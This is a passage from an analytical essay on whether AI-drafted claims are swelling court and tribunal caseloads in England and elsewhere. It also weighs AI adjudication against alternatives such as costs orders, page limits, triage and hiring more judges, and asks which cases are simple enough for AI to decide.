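The immigration tribunal's backlog nevertheless grew by 48%, because over the year it still received more appeals than it completed. Guy and Tomlinson point to research by the Institute for Fiscal Studies on what is driving record tribunal backlogs, which is a separate question from what is driving claims. The total for all tribunals, 887,000 open cases, is an even poorer measure of AI's influence, because more than half of them, about 467,000, are employment claims grouped under 7,600 lead cases.

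### Australia's Fair Work Commission

The strongest assertion that AI is responsible comes from Australia. Justice Adam Hatcher is president of the Fair Work Commission, a tribunal that handles disputes between workers and employers. In a speech quoted by Tomlinson and Meers, he said the Commission used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and he expected between 50,000 and 55,000 in 2025–26. He said "the only reasonable inference which can be drawn" was that AI was the principal cause. The Commission had increased its capacity, but cases were starting to take longer.

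The timing only partly fits his explanation. The largest percentage jump, about a third, came in the year to June 2024, when chatbots were much less capable and fewer people used them. Growth then slowed to 10% before picking up again. Hatcher said the disruption became clear during 2025, so AI may explain the recent growth better than the first jump. Australian legislation had also given the Commission new kinds of dispute to handle from 2023, including some about sexual harassment at work.

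Still, Hatcher has better evidence than most of the English judges who have commented. He has seen several years of growth in one tribunal, and his staff see the applications as they arrive. The Commission is also changing its forms to require applicants to disclose any use of AI. Some will not answer truthfully, but even imperfect answers would show whether people who use AI account for the growth. No English court can currently establish that from its published figures.

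### How to separate AI from other causes

More people sue when employers make more redundancies, when a department refuses more benefit applications or when Parliament creates new rights. The Renters' Rights Act, for example, gave tenants in England new rights on 1 May 2026. The ministry will publish the first full quarter of property tribunal figures under the Act in December, and any increase will be hard to attribute to AI because the Act could also have caused it.

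If AI is increasing the number of claims, claims from people without lawyers should be growing much faster than claims from people with lawyers. But the ministry has suspended its annual data on representation in employment tribunals while it combines the records of two computer systems. Even if the data showed this pattern, AI might not be the cause, because people who can no longer find an affordable lawyer have to represent themselves whether or not they use AI.

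It would also help to compare the number of claims with the number of events that could give rise to them. If the government refuses 50% more benefit applications and appeals also rise by 50%, people are no more inclined to appeal than before. If appeals rise by 50% while refusals stay level, people are responding differently to refusals, and AI becomes a serious possible explanation.

The legal academics Tomlinson and Meers consider how AI might be increasing the number of claims. It might tell people that a tribunal exists, help them recognise that their problem is a legal one, or make claims easier to write. Employment claims offer a way to distinguish these explanations, because a worker must normally contact the conciliation service Acas before going to a tribunal. If AI mainly makes people aware of their rights, more of them should contact Acas. If it mainly helps with writing, a larger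 share of those who contact Acas and do not settle should go on to file a claim.

AI is probably increasing the number of judicial reviews and employment claims. Judges in different courts have noticed litigants using AI, the increases began as the tools became common, and Judge Clarke could find no other obvious reason for the rise in his tribunals. It is unknown whether AI accounts for most of the increase or a small part of it. In the County Court, where Lord Briggs expects a surge in AI-assisted claims, the only clear surge is in parking claims.

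### Longer documents

A worker who once wrote two pages about her dismissal can now produce twenty with AI, and her employer's lawyers may feel obliged to answer every point. Judge Susan Walker, the president of the employment tribunals in Scotland, reported a high volume of correspondence, mostly from unrepresented people and often written with AI. Each letter takes up staff time even if it has no effect on the case. Judge Clarke said the recent increase includes more complex cases, whereas the surge during the pandemic in 2020 was mostly shorter claims.

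The tribunals have already responded to AI-generated submissions in applications for interim relief, an urgent order that can keep a dismissed employee on the payroll until the full hearing. Since 22 June 2026, joint guidance for England, Wales and Scotland has said that these submissions are often too long or unfocused. Tribunals may limit how much material they consider in these applications. The presidents are unlikely to have issued this guidance over a handful of documents, so it is better evidence than a passing complaint, but it covers only a small and unusually urgent part of the tribunals' work.

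Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* reported that property lawyers also complain of long and often meritless AI-written challenges, from landlord and tenant disputes to objections to planning applications. These lawyers know their field, but many act for the landlords and developers whom the challenges inconvenience. In October the Administrative Court also reported significant pressure from urgent applications, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Administrative Court publishes 2026 judicial review guide*. An increase in urgent cases would strain the court even if each document were short.

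The length of claims would be easy to measure. Many now arrive electronically, so HMCTS could compare the average number of words in a claim in 2022 and 2026, for people with and without lawyers, without guessing who had used AI. Until someone does this, the evidence that documents have become longer consists of consistent reports from people who read them for work.

### Fabricated citations and weak arguments

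Fabricated citations are the most visible sign of poor AI-assisted work. In *Harber v HMRC*, a 2023 tax case, a litigant without a lawyer relied on nine tribunal decisions that did not exist. Lawyers have also cited fictitious cases. In a 2025 case against Qatar National Bank, a solicitor relied on his client's research and filed a document citing 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist.

One UK tally of suspected and confirmed fabricated citations had reached 100 by October 2026. Comparing that figure with the 82,000 claims defended in the County Court in a single quarter doesn't give an error rate, because a false citation becomes publicly known only if someone looks it up and a judge or reporter then mentions it. Most small claims end without a published judgment, so a search of published judgments, such as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's for 2026, will miss most of the hearings at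 which litigants in person appear.

The tally could also rise because judges and opponents have become more suspicious. It leaves out misdescribed cases and weak arguments, which may do more harm. If Vos is right that hallucinations will soon disappear, the tally will level off even though the weak arguments continue.

Judges find it difficult to tell whether AI wrote a document. In a judicial review against Staffordshire County Council, a mother without a lawyer used the word "academicity" when responding to the argument that her case had become academic (that deciding it would make no practical difference). According to 2 Hare Court (2026), a barristers' chambers, Mr Justice Kimblin had never read the word until that week, when another litigant without a lawyer used it in a different case. He suspected AI, and he was also troubled that the mother's argument did not refer to the key authorities.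 People without lawyers were overlooking key authorities long before AI existed. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court judge raises concerns over litigants in person* reported that he accepted his concern "may be ill-founded".

Bad AI-assisted documents may be no worse than what litigants wrote before, and the Lady Chief Justice's favourable remarks suggest that some AI-assisted submissions are better. An organised chronology with one false citation may take less time to deal with than forty handwritten pages in no order. To measure the change, someone would have to compare similar cases from before and after AI became common, because a collection of AI's mistakes doesn't include a baseline.

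### Good claims that people can now bring

Some of the extra claims are ones people should always have been able to bring. An Oxford student used AI to win a case against the energy company SSE, which had far greater resources. One success doesn't show how often this happens, but a lawyer's fees could have made this kind of claim pointless.

Lord Briggs calls AI a potential "boon for access to justice". His 2016 review found that the system's main weakness was poor access for people with small and moderate claims, and the online court he recommended would have helped them put a grievance into legal form. The government accepted the idea but did not build that part of it. Chatbots now do something similar, but the court has no control over what they produce. Lord Briggs told the April conference that the last time he asked ChatGPT and Google's AI the same legal question, they gave him opposite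 answers, both of them persuasive.

Benefit appeals are the best evidence that people with good claims were not making them. Claimants win 60% of the appeals that reach a hearing, and 67% of those about Personal Independence Payment, so some people who never appealed would probably have won. People who appeal only because of AI may have weaker cases on average than those who would have appealed anyway, but even if their success rate were well below 60%, thousands of them could still receive money they were owed.

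According to EconoTimes, the Work Rights Centre, a charity that advises workers, says that AI may help workers understand their rights but that unfocused claims add to the tribunals' work. It also blames the delays on a shortage of judges, reduced access to legal advice and slow administration.

A good claim can take more of a court's time than a bad one. In judicial review, for example, a judge can refuse permission for a hopeless claim after reading the papers, but an arguable one needs a full hearing. If AI mostly helps people who deserve to win, each additional claim will take more of a judge's time than a hopeless one would, and the courts will have much less justification for turning it away.

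## Whether AI decisions would relieve the courts

If claims keep rising, the courts will have to respond, but that alone does not justify letting AI decide cases. The argument for AI adjudication needs four more premises: the courts cannot get the money for enough judges, AI tools that only assist judges would save too little time, AI decisions would save enough, and no milder measure would work as well. Lord Briggs defended the first two in his Oxford address. He thought the courts would have to automate much of their response to AI-written claims, but left it to the public to choose whether machines should replace judges.

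### Whether AI assistance would be enough

Lord Briggs said that using AI for summaries, research and case management would not raise productivity nearly enough to cope with a tsunami of claims. He gave no figures, and whether he is right depends on how many claims arrive. Single employment claims grew by 28% in the year to mid-2026. To keep up with that much extra work, a court has to cut the time it spends on each case by 22%. If its judges spend 44% of their time reading and writing, and AI halves that, they will just keep up. But they also have to check what the AI produces, so the saving would be smaller. If claims double, the time per case has to halve, which no summarising tool could achieve while judges still listen to witnesses. AI assistance might therefore be enough for increases like those in the tribunals so far, but not for the increase that Lord Briggs predicts.

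He also rejected raising court fees to deter claims, citing the Supreme Court's 2017 judgment against employment tribunal fees. That judgment allows some fees, but the court objected to those that people could not reasonably afford or that made a small claim pointless to bring. A steep increase in the fees for small claims would risk both problems.

### An illustrative court

In an example with invented figures, a court receives 1,280 cases a month, but its judges have time to decide only 1,000 average cases. AI then takes over the simple cases, which make up 60% of the total, or 768 a month. Judges review 15% of the AI's decisions (about 115), and each review takes half the time a judge would normally spend on the case. The judges still decide the other 512 cases themselves.

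If all cases take equal time, the judges now need 512 units of time for their own cases and about 58 for reviews. The total of 570 is less than half of what they needed before.

But simple cases are probably quicker than hard ones. Suppose a simple case takes 0.5 units and a hard case 1.75. The average is still one unit, so the court still needs 1,280 units without AI. With AI, the 512 hard cases take 896 units and the reviews about 29, for a total of 925. AI decides as many cases as before but saves only 28% of the judges' time, because simple cases took up little of it. The court can keep up with new claims and has about 75 units a month to spare, so clearing a backlog of 1,000 average cases would take more than a year. It would take less than three months if all cases took equal time.

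| Judge time needed each month (the court has 1,000 units) | All cases take equal time | Simple cases are quicker |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decisions | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| AI decides the simple cases | 570 | 925 |
| AI decides them, and simple claims double | 627 | 954 |
| AI decides them, and all claims double | 1,139 | 1,850 |

### Judge time and the review rate

AI decisions would save judges' time only in cases a judge would otherwise have handled. Most County Court claims never reach a judge, so counting every claim as a potential saving would greatly overestimate the benefit.

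The value of a claim is also a poor guide to the time it takes. In a small claim, a judge may have to explain the procedure to two people without lawyers and work out from what they say what the real dispute is. Australia's Federal Court assigned its judges 861 proceedings brought by people representing themselves in 2025–26, up from 477 the year before. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) presented the increase as a sign of the workload such cases bring, though the court's figures do not link the increase to AI. If small claims between litigants in person take a long time, AI could save more time by deciding them, provided it can decide them properly. The Ministry of Justice would need to know how long judges spend on each type of case before relying on any such saving.

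In the court where simple cases are quicker, the spare time disappears if judges have to review 54% of the AI's decisions, or 27% if each review is a complete rehearing. Even 15% could be too many, because people are more likely to ask for a review if the dispute is complicated or they feel strongly about it. If each of those cases takes as long as an average case, the judges need 1,011 units and are overloaded again. Asking for a review would also be easy, since the chatbot that drafted the claim could draft the request in seconds.

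### Cheaper decisions and new claims

When a service becomes cheaper or faster, people use it more. Economists call this induced demand, and the standard example is a widened road that fills with new traffic. AI drafting has already made it cheaper to start a claim, and AI decisions would also reduce the cost of resolving it.

The decorator with the unpaid £900 invoice still had costs of £200 after a chatbot prepared his claim for free. Suppose £120 of that was for the day's work he would lose by attending a hearing. If AI decides on the documents alone, his costs fall to £80. With a 60% chance of winning, the smallest claim worth bringing drops from about £330 to about £130. He might also get his answer in days instead of months. Local Government Lawyer reported Sir Geoffrey Vos's prediction that people will accept a machine for routine legal questions almost automatically once they see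 that it is far quicker and cheaper. He was talking about parties who already have a dispute to resolve, but the same advantages would appeal to people who now let a dispute drop.

If the number of claims of every kind doubled, the illustrative court would be overloaded on either assumption about judge time. That is pessimistic, because quick AI decisions should mainly attract claims that AI would decide. If only the simple claims doubled, the judges would have at most 954 units of work and would still cope. But some claims that look simple will turn out to be hard. If one in ten of the new claims did, and each of those took 1.75 units, the judges would have about 1,085 units of work. How well claims are sorted therefore matters more than how many new ones there are.

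Defendants might also contest claims they now settle, such as a shop that refunds £300 to avoid sending someone to a hearing. But Lord Reed has suggested that more people may settle before court if they can use AI to predict the result. The English pilots cannot show which effect would be larger, because none of them lets AI decide anything. Lord Briggs cites Brazil, whose judges average nine decisions per working day and whose courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases. This shows that a very productive court system can still have an enormous backlog, though it does not prove that fast decisions attract claims.

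New claims are not necessarily a problem, since a rising caseload can be a sign of better access to justice, as Guy and Tomlinson note. Better access may be a better reason for AI decisions than relief for judges, who could remain as busy as ever, but it depends even more on the decisions being good.

### Costs orders

Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor (the minister responsible for the courts), argued in September 2026 that judges should use costs orders to limit "AI slop". Long documents used to be expensive because somebody had to pay a lawyer to write them. AI has removed that restraint, so Buckland wanted judges to make litigants pay for the unreasonable expense their documents cause. He saw no need for special rules on AI because part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules already allows costs orders for unreasonable conduct (So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit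 AI slop litigation*). Judges would warn litigants at the start that they must check their authorities and facts, and leave out irrelevant or repetitive material.

Buckland distinguished people who sincerely believe a false statement by AI from people who keep relying on a case after learning that it does not exist. Many litigants in person are probably in the first group. The Law Gazette reported that members of Facebook divorce groups often advise each other to use AI to save money, with little understanding that its answers can be wrong. An order to pay £2,000 could ruin a litigant in person but have little effect on a large company. Fear of such an order could also deter people with good claims.

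Costs orders would be weakest in small claims, where Lord Briggs expects the most new claims, because parties there face little costs risk unless they behave unreasonably. A judge would have to spend time deciding whether a party had behaved unreasonably, and an order against someone with no money may never be paid. Buckland did not offer evidence that such orders reduce the number or length of documents.

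Judges can also use costs to reward careful use of AI. In November 2026, Mr Justice Sweeting allowed two pensioners to recover the £1,488 they had spent on an AI legal research tool. They had borrowed the money from a relative, and had successfully appealed against an order that put their home at risk. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judge found the tool had made a real contribution to their case, and thought it would be odd if lawyers could use AI while litigants in person effectively could not. He added that other litigants would not recover such costs automatically. The ruling helps only litigants who can pay for the tool upfront and who then win their case.

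The law firm DWF recommends a stronger sanction, the civil restraint order, in *AI, litigants in person and the rise of 'legal spam'* (2026). The order stops someone from bringing further claims or applications without a judge's permission. It suits a person who repeatedly brings hopeless cases, but would have little effect on a surge of claims from thousands of people who bring one each.

### Limits on documents and rules about AI

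Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal warned in October 2026 that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people who file irrelevant AI-written submissions. She was ruling in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, in which a man without a lawyer told her he had relied on AI. Judges are a limited resource, she wrote, and will not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. She did not set a cap on filings. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) also quoted Amy Salyzyn, a law professor, who pointed out that judges still have to receive long documents and consider how to deal with them. Shorter explanations would save judges time, but people without lawyers may lose without understanding why.

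Sir Colin Birss has proposed limiting litigants in person to perhaps five pages to explain their case, with as many exhibits as they want, and said of the idea, "I propose to do it." He pointed out that the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already have page limits, according to *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026). The article also mentions a litigant in person who filed a 300-page skeleton argument, a document meant to outline a party's case.

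A page limit is probably the cheapest of these measures and one of the fairest. A chatbot can produce five pages as easily as 300, so the limit hardly burdens litigants who use one. It is harder on people who write without AI and struggle to select what matters, and judges would need discretion to make exceptions for them. But a page limit reduces only the time spent reading each case, and litigants could move the excess into the exhibits.

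The Civil Justice Council, an official body that advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has concentrated on the reliability of documents. It asked a working group chaired by Birss whether the courts needed rules on how lawyers use AI to prepare documents. Under the group's 15 recommendations, made in October 2026, witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, so that the court hears their evidence in their own words. Experts would have to disclose any such use in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the group rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare their use of AI, because they are already responsible for what they file.

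These proposals would do little to relieve the courts. According to the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the group's terms of reference covered only legal representatives, but most of the concern about volume relates to people without them. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reported that the group did recommend that the council and the rule committee consider guidance for litigants in person "as a matter of urgency". If that led to the same declaration for everyone, many litigants in person could not truthfully sign it, because a chatbot had helped them write their account of events. They would have to start again without the help that, according to Birss, often makes their cases clearer.

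### Triage, mediation and case management

The online court that Lord Briggs proposed in 2016 would have dealt with weak documents before they were filed. Its automated triage would have helped people set out their claims, giving judges the relevant facts in a standard order. That should save time in both simple and hard cases. The law firm CMS has suggested that a similar system that Vos proposed for use before a claim begins might help with fabricated citations. Triage puts most of the burden on people who have difficulty using computers, and Lord Briggs said the online court would depend on helping them.

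Vos has proposed that AI should drive the mediation stage of the online money claims service, so that the parties regularly receive logical proposals for settling. Lord Reed thought this might help more litigants to resolve claims without a hearing, according to Legal Futures' *Let AI help manage cases, says president of Supreme Court*. He said companies such as eBay and Airbnb already handle disputes in a similar way, but he did not want the civil courts to become like them.

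Mediation has the same limitation as AI decisions if it mostly settles simple cases. In the illustrative court, settling one hard case saves as much judge time as settling three or four simple ones. Mediation also carries a risk for litigants in person. If the court's own system recommends that the café owner settle for £700, she may give up a good defence because she assumes a judge would order the same amount.

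Lord Reed also supported AI case management, which could make the courts more accessible if it were easy to use and left people feeling that the court had heard them. Vos expected AI to make very minor decisions, such as extending a deadline by a few days. Court staff already make many of these decisions, so AI would relieve staff more than judges. AI could save judges more time by identifying cases that are not ready for trial, since a hearing that collapses on the day wastes everyone's time. Scottish Legal News reported that the Ministry of Justice plans to test this in the Crown Court. Litigants in person would suffer most from a system that enforced every deadline rigidly, because they are the most likely to miss one by mistake.

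The history of the online court suggests that none of this will happen quickly. In 2016, Lord Briggs recommended that a special committee write the court's rules. Parliament created the committee in 2022, but it had not issued any final rules by May 2026. AI adjudication would need legislation and would be at least as slow. Judges can already make costs orders, and page limits do not need an Act of Parliament.

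### More judges

Hiring more judges would relieve the courts without anyone having to sort simple cases from hard ones, and it would place no new burden on litigants in person. The illustrative court needs 28% more judges to keep up with its 1,280 cases. The obstacle is money, which Lord Briggs doubted taxpayers would provide.

Jennifer Leitch, who directs Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project, has proposed separate courts for people without lawyers, with judges and staff who plan for their needs. In the project's *Imagining a Possible Future*, she argued that such courts could reduce delay and let people participate properly, and mentioned an experiment in a Toronto criminal court. She acknowledged that it may be hard to justify setting aside judges and courtrooms already in short supply.

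AI decisions would cost money too, both for the system and for the people who supervise it. In the illustrative court, they would save as much judge time as hiring 71% more judges would add if all cases take equal time, but only as much as hiring 36% more if simple cases are quicker. The ministry would have to compare the cost of the AI system with the cost of hiring that many judges, which it cannot do until it knows how long simple cases take.

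## Which cases are simple enough

AI can reduce judges' work only if the courts know which cases to give it. In the speech that Hilborne reported, Lord Sales gave examples of suitable cases but no test for identifying them. His examples were low-value civil disputes and regulatory, planning and welfare decisions. He excluded more serious criminal proceedings.

These examples rest on different grounds. The low value of a case limits what a mistake can cost. Lord Sales drew the regulatory, planning and welfare examples from the article 6 case law on specialist decision-makers. That case law may help to make an AI decision lawful, but it doesn't make these cases easier to decide.

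Each of these fields contains both routine and very difficult decisions. A planning authority deals with kitchen extensions and with whole new suburbs. In *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers, Lord Sales quoted a ministerial estimate that a typical housing development application runs to 4,000 pages and takes up to 18 months. A regulator may fine a company for filing its accounts late, or decide whether a nurse can keep working.

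The lecture is also hard to reconcile with his choice of welfare. Lord Sales said that AI was not well adapted, at least for now, to evaluative judgments such as whether a person is "of good character". He wanted humans to remain as "safety-valves" who could produce a fair result in an unusual case, and thought this might matter particularly in welfare and social housing. His 2026 suggestion keeps a human, but only in a court that becomes involved after AI has decided. If someone accepts a wrong refusal because an appeal seems too difficult, no human would consider their case.

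### Where other judges would draw the line

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a London conference in June 2026 that there was "definitely scope" for using AI in decision-making. *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that her examples were straightforward traffic or parking disputes. Traffic cases range from driving in a bus lane, which is usually a civil matter, to speeding, a criminal offence for which a driver can lose their licence. Her examples don't settle whether speeding cases are simple enough for AI to decide, and neither do Lord Sales's remarks, which excluded only "more serious" criminal proceedings.

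Lord Briggs draws the line according to what a person could lose. In his Oxford address, he guessed that the average taxpayer might be happy for a robot to decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle sold on eBay. He expected a "hard-to-define threshold or spectrum" between such cases and those that people would still want a human to decide, and thought it could shift over time.

His guess came from discussions during his review of the civil courts ten years earlier, before anyone had used ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what people want now. It also concerns the public, whereas Wiggin's *AI and Justice* describes a threshold below which litigants might accept AI decisions. A taxpayer who likes the idea of cheap AI judges may feel differently from a buyer who has just lost her case to one.

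Sir Geoffrey Vos looks more at the type of task. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (Vos, 2026), he suggested that AI decisions might start with "largely algorithmic" questions, such as damages for personal injury or medical negligence, or the value of shares in a dispute between shareholders. These can involve millions of pounds, so a category based on low value would exclude them. They also involve more than calculation. A formula can add up the cost of lifelong care, but somebody must first decide how long the patient will live and what care she needs, and the two sides' experts often disagree.

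Vos also pointed out that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, 90% of them reportedly without a human involved. But eBay writes its own rules and holds the record of the payment, and a disappointed buyer can still go to court. A court has to apply rules that Parliament and other judges made, often to events that nobody recorded.

Lord Briggs would leave this "democratic question" to the public, and especially to taxpayers, who would have to pay for the human judges. A minister quoted in Howard Kennedy's *Navigating the future of justice* was "pretty sure" that machines would be able to decide cases, and said the question was whether they should.

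Lord Briggs is right that judges have no special authority to decide how much public money to spend on human judgment. But a majority vote is a poor safeguard if the risk falls on a minority. Most taxpayers will never claim a disability benefit, and they might readily accept AI decisions for those who do. Even if Parliament chose the categories, someone would still have to decide whether each case belonged in one.

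### Five features of a simple case

People who call a case simple may have any of five features in mind:

- little money is at stake;
- the rule is clear, so that two people who agreed on the facts would reach the same result;
- the parties agree on the facts, or a reliable record settles them;
- the documents are enough, and nobody needs to hear a witness;
- the consequences for the person are limited, and a court could reverse them.

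The rule, the facts and the type of evidence affect how hard a case is to decide, while the money and other consequences at stake affect how much harm a wrong decision does. A quarrel between neighbours over a £60 fence panel can be hard to decide, though a mistake would do little harm. If a tenant in England owes at least three months' rent and the landlord has followed the procedure, the judge generally has to order her out, however sympathetic her reasons. That case is easy to decide because the rule is clear and bank statements prove the facts, but a wrong decision could make her lose her home.

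The amount of money at stake is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether a case is simple enough for AI. The judge in *VP Evans* thought a tax application involving about £15 million was suitable for AI. A small claim can also have serious consequences. A defendant who loses a £300 claim and does not pay within a month will normally have the judgment on her credit record for six years, which may prevent her from getting a mortgage.

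A clear rule can still produce an unreasonable result. Lord Sales discussed an example in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture in Singapore. The amount of Universal Credit that a working claimant receives depends on her wages in each monthly assessment period. To suit the computer system, the regulations counted wages in the period when she received them. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, two months' wages could count in one period and greatly reduce her benefit. Everyone agreed on the facts, and the arithmetic was correct. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held in *Johnson* that the arrangement was irrational. The system used simple automation, not AI, but the same danger applies to AI because officials can make a rule clear by leaving out the circumstances that matter.

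A case is therefore best defined as simple enough for AI to decide if a clear rule gives a defensible result, the parties agree on the facts or a reliable record settles them, and the consequences are limited and reversible. The amount of money at stake is only a rough guide to the consequences. The fourth feature adds little, because a court rarely needs witnesses if the facts are agreed or recorded.

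### Four cases that look simple

A claim for a delayed flight can be close to ideal for AI, but even a small claim can raise an unsettled point of law. Suppose a passenger flies from Manchester to Málaga and arrives three hours and forty minutes late. UK law sets the compensation for that distance at £350, and the airport's records show when the plane arrived. The airline owes nothing, however, if it can prove that the delay resulted from "extraordinary circumstances" that it could not reasonably have avoided, and passengers and airlines have litigated the meaning of those words for years. In 2024 the Supreme Court, with Lord Sales among the justices, heard a claim for about £220 from a couple whose flight the airline had cancelled because the captain was ill. The court held that a captain's illness was not extraordinary, although the first two judges to hear the claim had sided with the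 airline. The ruling made thousands of later claims simpler.

In the second case, a landlord keeps a tenant's £400 deposit and says she burned the worktop. She says the burn was there when she moved in, and each accuses the other of lying. The amount is small and the rule is clear, since a tenant must pay for damage beyond fair wear and tear. The only difficulty is establishing the facts. England's deposit protection schemes already resolve many such disputes on documents alone, with human adjudicators. They can do this because the landlord has to prove the damage and usually loses if he has no inventory or photographs from the start of the tenancy. An AI system could follow the same method, but the method would work much less well if the landlord produced a signed inventory and the tenant said he had forged her signature. A judge would then want to question them both.

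The third case is one of Smith's parking disputes. A council's photographs show a car on double yellow lines for 25 minutes, and the driver says her passenger was having a severe asthma attack, which a hospital record may confirm. The facts are easy to establish, but the rule is not enough to decide the case, because the question is whether to excuse her. Unless she has a legal defence, even a human adjudicator on the parking tribunal can generally only recommend that the council cancel the penalty. Summers, in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, argues that human involvement should depend on how far a decision calls for "empathy, judgement or discretion". By that test, an ordinary parking appeal needs very little human involvement, but this one needs more, even though the penalty is the same.

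Finally, a woman with arthritis claims Personal Independence Payment, the disability benefit, because she cannot walk far. She scores four points if she can walk more than 50 but no more than 200 metres, and at least eight if she cannot walk more than 50. Eight points entitle her to about £30 a week, or more than £4,500 over a three-year award, while four points alone entitle her to nothing. The thresholds are exact, but a distance counts only if she can cover it safely, repeatedly, in a reasonable time and "to an acceptable standard", and her condition varies from day to day. No record shows how far she can walk on most days, so whoever decides must weigh her own account against medical reports that may not include any measurement of that distance.

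| | Little money | Clear rule | Settled facts | Documents enough | Limited consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed flight | Yes | Yes, unless the airline pleads extraordinary circumstances | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| £400 deposit | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Usually |
| Parking and asthma attack | Yes | No | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Walking distance | No | Only partly | No | Often not | No |

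Only the flight claim meets the definition, and only if the airline has no arguable defence. When the rule is clear and nobody disputes the facts, the loser has little reason to fight, so most such claims should end in payment or in a default judgment that no judge considers. Defended cases tend to involve some uncertainty. The main exception is a defendant who contests good claims in the hope that people will give up. AI could greatly help passengers facing an airline like that, but there may be far fewer such cases than the phrase "low-value civil disputes" suggests.

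### Sorting cases before anyone has heard them

Somebody has to classify a case as simple before a judge or an AI system decides it. The value is on the claim form, but the other features emerge only as the case develops. The court can't know whether the airline will blame the weather until the airline files its defence. The court would have to sort cases after the defence arrives, and sort some again when new evidence appears.

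A litigant in person may leave out the fact that makes her case hard because she does not know that it matters. The woman with arthritis might write that she walks to the shop, 150 metres away, and not mention that she stops three times on the way and spends the afternoon in bed. The tenant might not know that her landlord had to protect her deposit in an approved scheme. If he failed to, the court can order him to return the deposit and pay her between one and three times that amount, so her £400 claim could be worth up to £1,600. A judge who suspected this could ask about it. Other people keep quiet out of embarrassment, for instance about a mental illness or a violent partner.

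AI may help with this. The Lady Chief Justice has spoken favourably of AI-assisted submissions, as has Vos, whose colleagues had found many of them generally better than what litigants in person used to produce. A good intake system could also ask the follow-up questions that a judge would. But a clearer document may still be incomplete. A chatbot that has only what the tenant typed may turn her unusual story into a standard deposit claim, leaving out the stray details that would have made a judge curious.

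If judges sorted the cases, the sorting could use up the time that AI saved. In the illustrative court where simple cases are quicker, judges had 925 units of work a month and 1,000 units of time. If sorting took an extra tenth of a unit for each of the 1,280 cases, it would add 128 units and overload the judges again.

Software could sort claims using almost none of judges' time, but it would send some simple claims to judges and leave some hard ones to AI. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claims are hard, and a system sends judges 80 of them along with 90 simple claims. AI then decides the other 830 claims, 20 of which are hard. A more cautious setting might send judges 95 hard claims and 270 simple ones, so they would hear 180 more simple claims in order to catch 15 more hard ones. These figures are invented, but any sorting system involves this trade-off. A judge soon notices that a case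 in front of her is simple, but nobody may notice that AI has decided a hard one.

### Transfer to a human judge

The initial sorting of cases may not need to be perfect if a case can move to a human judge before AI decides it. How well this safeguard works depends on who can trigger the transfer.

One model is article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation, which Parliament added in 2025. It requires organisations that make significant automated decisions about people to tell them so and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A similar right in court would let the tenant ask for a judge without explaining why her case was hard, which she may be unable to do. It would not help someone who did not realise that anything was wrong.

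Companies could abuse the same right. An airline facing 5,000 claims could ask for a judge in every one, knowing that some passengers would give up while they waited. The court could require reasons for a request, but parties with lawyers could supply those most easily. Parliament might require reasons only from businesses, though an airline would object that a fair trial gives both sides the same opportunities.

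The AI system could also refer cases to a human itself. In *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales suggested using AI for triage, with "red flags" that prompt a human to look more closely. Such a system could easily flag the allegation of forgery or the asthma attack. In disability claims, it might have to flag nearly everything and so save little time. Lord Sales also recognised that someone can always present relevant factors that the algorithm wasn't trained to handle. In his Singapore lecture, he warned that badly designed systems may fail to escalate complex cases.

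Litigants and software would miss different cases, so either should be able to start a transfer to a judge, as should any court staff who notice a problem. Only a judge should be able to refuse a transfer. The Ministry of Justice should have no say in individual transfers, because it saves money whenever a case stays with AI. Judges could also hear in full a random sample of the cases sorted as simple. If three in every hundred depended on something missing from the papers, the court would learn how often its sorting failed, even if no litigant had complained.

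## How well AI systems decide legal cases

Even perfectly identifying the simple cases would achieve little if AI then decided them badly. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models on the same kinds of legal problems as judges, lawyers and members of the public. The models applied clear rules more consistently than people, but were poor at weighing a rule against unusual circumstances. They also sometimes changed their decisions when researchers swapped the order of the two sides' arguments.

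### What it means to decide well

People want judges to be fair, but fairness has several parts, including accuracy and fidelity to the law, and some of them conflict, as Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* points out. In the dispute over the decorator's £900 invoice, a good decision-maker might have to meet five standards:

- reach the result that the law requires on the evidence;
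- agree with what human judges would decide;
- treat like cases alike, so that another decorator with the same contract and photographs gets the same result;
- give reasons that really explain the result;
- resist manipulation, so that neither side wins through clever wording.

An AI system can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a system that always ordered the customer to pay would treat like cases alike but decide many of them wrongly.

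Agreement with judges is the easiest standard to measure, because courts keep records of past decisions, but it is a poor test when judges disagree. Suppose judges are right in 85% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated. Two judges would then agree in only about 75% of cases. A system that was always right would agree with a judge in 85% of cases and appear to be wrong in the rest. If judges made some of the same mistakes, a system that copied those mistakes could score higher than one that was always right.

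An AI system's measured accuracy also depends on whose decisions it is compared with. Claimants win 67% of the Personal Independence Payment appeals that reach a hearing, so a system that perfectly matched the officials' original decisions in those cases would be wrong about two times out of three by the tribunal's standard.

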